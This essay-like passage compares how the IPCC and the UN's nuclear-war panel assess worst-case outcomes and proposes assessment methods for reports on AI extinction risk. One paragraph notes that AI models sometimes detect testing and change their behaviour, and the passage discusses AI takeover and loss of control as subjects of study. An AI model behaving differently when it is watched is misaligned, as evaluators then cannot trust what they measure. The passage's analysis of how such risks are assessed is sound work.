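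### How much attention high warming gets

In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), Jehn, Kemp and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mention different amounts of warming. In the first four assessments, the mentions were split roughly equally between temperatures above and below 2°C. In the sixth, only 14% were of temperatures above 2°C, although Jehn and colleagues thought the world was likely to pass that level.

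A count of mentions is a crude measure. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set goals of 1.5°C and "well below" 2°C, and then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, so it is not surprising that those numbers became more common. Authors can also discuss extreme warming by naming a scenario without mentioning a temperature. But the shift shows how governments' questions can influence what scientists write about, even when no one tells them to leave anything out.

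Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and ten colleagues took the argument further in "Climate Endgame", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They asked whether climate change could lead to worldwide collapse or eventually to human extinction, and called the subject dangerously underexplored. They didn't claim that extinction was likely or give it a probability. Instead, they proposed research on four questions:

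- whether climate change could cause mass extinctions of species
- how it could kill or sicken people on a huge scale
- how it could set off chains of other crises, such as wars and financial collapse
- how to combine all this with other global dangers in one assessment

They also wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. They estimated that if emissions and population growth are both high, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today.

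Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that implausibly high emissions scenarios were already overrepresented in climate research. Critics most often object to RCP8.5, a scenario with about 4.3°C of warming by 2100. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that presenting RCP8.5 as business as usual was misleading, because it assumes an enormous growth in coal use that has become increasingly unlikely. The IPCC judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low in its 2021 report.

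The critics are right about RCP8.5, but this doesn't fully answer Kemp and colleagues. Researchers can assume extreme emissions and still estimate only wheat yields or the number of hot days. Hundreds of such studies wouldn't show whether a society under that much stress would collapse. Severe warming is also possible with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

An assessment can't easily correct an imbalance in the research it reviews. The IPCC points out that it runs no models of its own and doesn't own the scenarios it assesses. AI reports have the same problem. They can review published research on deception or loss of control, but there is much less research on how those might end in everyone's death.

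### The IPCC's next report

The IPCC's seventh assessment will be the first with a chapter dedicated to abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a system such as an ice sheet reorganises, often irreversibly. The plan for the chapter in the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026) includes the limits of the evidence, the consequences of such events and possible early warning signs, but doesn't mention human extinction.

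At a workshop in Paris in November 2025, participants objected to the phrase "low-likelihood" because it made people think the IPCC had assessed the probability and found it to be low, when often nobody knew the probability. They proposed "High Impact Potential" for events with severe consequences and a poorly known likelihood, according to WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026). The proposal is the participants', not the IPCC's, but it would suit AI well, because a minister who reads that extinction is a "low-likelihood" outcome would also assume that someone had worked out the odds.

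### The UN panel on nuclear war

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of a nuclear war. The UN had last commissioned such a study in the 1980s. The resolution, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), requires the panel to examine the local, regional and global effects over days, weeks and decades. Its subjects include the climate, radiation, public health, farming and the world economy.

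The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China voted in favour, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States abstained in committee in November and is listed as not voting in December. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* notes that France and the United Kingdom had reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote against the resolution in committee, but none did.

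Britain's ambassador, David Riley, explained the country's vote in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. He argued that the world had known the facts for decades, that a panel could produce no "new" evidence, and that its aims were ill-defined. The usual objection to discussing extinction from AI is almost the opposite, that too little is known, so governments can evidently oppose studying a catastrophe whether the evidence is weak or strong. Climate models have improved greatly since the 1980s, which weakens Britain's claim that a panel could produce nothing new.

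Ana María Cetto, the Mexican physicist who chairs the panel, told governments about its progress in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025). The panel first met in September 2025 and divided its work into the physical effects of nuclear explosions, the direct harm to people and ecosystems, and the wider damage to economies and governments. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a public consultation the panel held in New York in April 2026. The work was still under way in November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027.

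The resolution doesn't contain the word "extinction" either, but the panel will find it hard to avoid the question. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a summary of a Stanford University lecture, gives estimates of deaths in a nuclear war that range from none to everyone on Earth. Explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and ruin harvests, and this, together with the breakdown of society, might kill about ten times as many. RAND, by contrast, thought some people would probably survive.

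Governments asked the nuclear panel what would happen in a nuclear war, not how likely one is. Scientists can study the effects of a war without predicting what presidents and generals will do. The General Assembly could have asked the UN Panel on AI a similar question about loss of control but didn't. The AI Panel's members are still free to ask it themselves.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

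Climate scientists have a much better basis for describing worst cases than AI researchers do. Scientists have understood since the nineteenth century how carbon dioxide traps heat. Researchers can run a climate model on the last hundred years and compare the result with thermometer readings, or use ice cores and sediments to study much warmer and colder periods. When they underestimated sea-level rise in 2001, satellite measurements revealed the error within a few years.

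Nobody can test a theory of AI takeover in this way, because no earlier period had machines more capable than people, and experiments on today's systems may not apply to their successors. AI models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring ice sheets. A report that took as long as an IPCC assessment would describe AI systems that companies had already replaced many times.

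The contrast is smaller for the worst climate outcomes. WCRP and IPCC note that direct measurements of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current system that helps keep Europe mild, go back only to the 2000s. Satellite records of the ice sheets start in the 1990s. The workshop's participants also questioned whether any past period truly matches the present, because people are changing the climate at an unprecedented speed. Climate scientists also have to combine incomplete evidence with judgement when they assess tipping points, though they understand the underlying physics far better than anyone understands how a superintelligence would behave.

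### Methods that AI reports could borrow

The IPCC's probability scale would be the least useful thing to copy, because it would make guesses about extinction look like measurements. Several of its other methods require no probability at all:

- Authors rate the evidence and the agreement among experts separately. "Limited evidence, low agreement" tells readers more than "opinion varies".
- They judge causes and consequences separately. Authors could be very unsure whether people will lose control of AI but more confident about what would follow if they did.
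- They present the worst case separately from the main findings, as the IPCC did for sea level in 2021, and explain what it depends on.
- They state what a range or a list leaves out, as the IPCC did in 2007.
- Each author writes down a judgement before the group discusses it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest this because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

The UN Panel could have used the last method with little effort. If all 40 members had privately written down whether they considered extinction plausible, and the Panel had published the totals, governments would know whether the "broad consensus" hid the concerns of two members or twenty. The totals wouldn't show who was right, and a panel chosen for regional balance isn't a representative sample of experts. But they would have recorded the disagreement without members having to agree on how to describe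 it.

An entry on extinction could then be short. It could report the disagreement, as the UN Panel's September brief does, and rate the evidence as limited and the agreement as low. It could also explain what the outcome depends on, such as whether AI systems can keep running without human workers, and say which test results or incidents would make its authors more or less worried.
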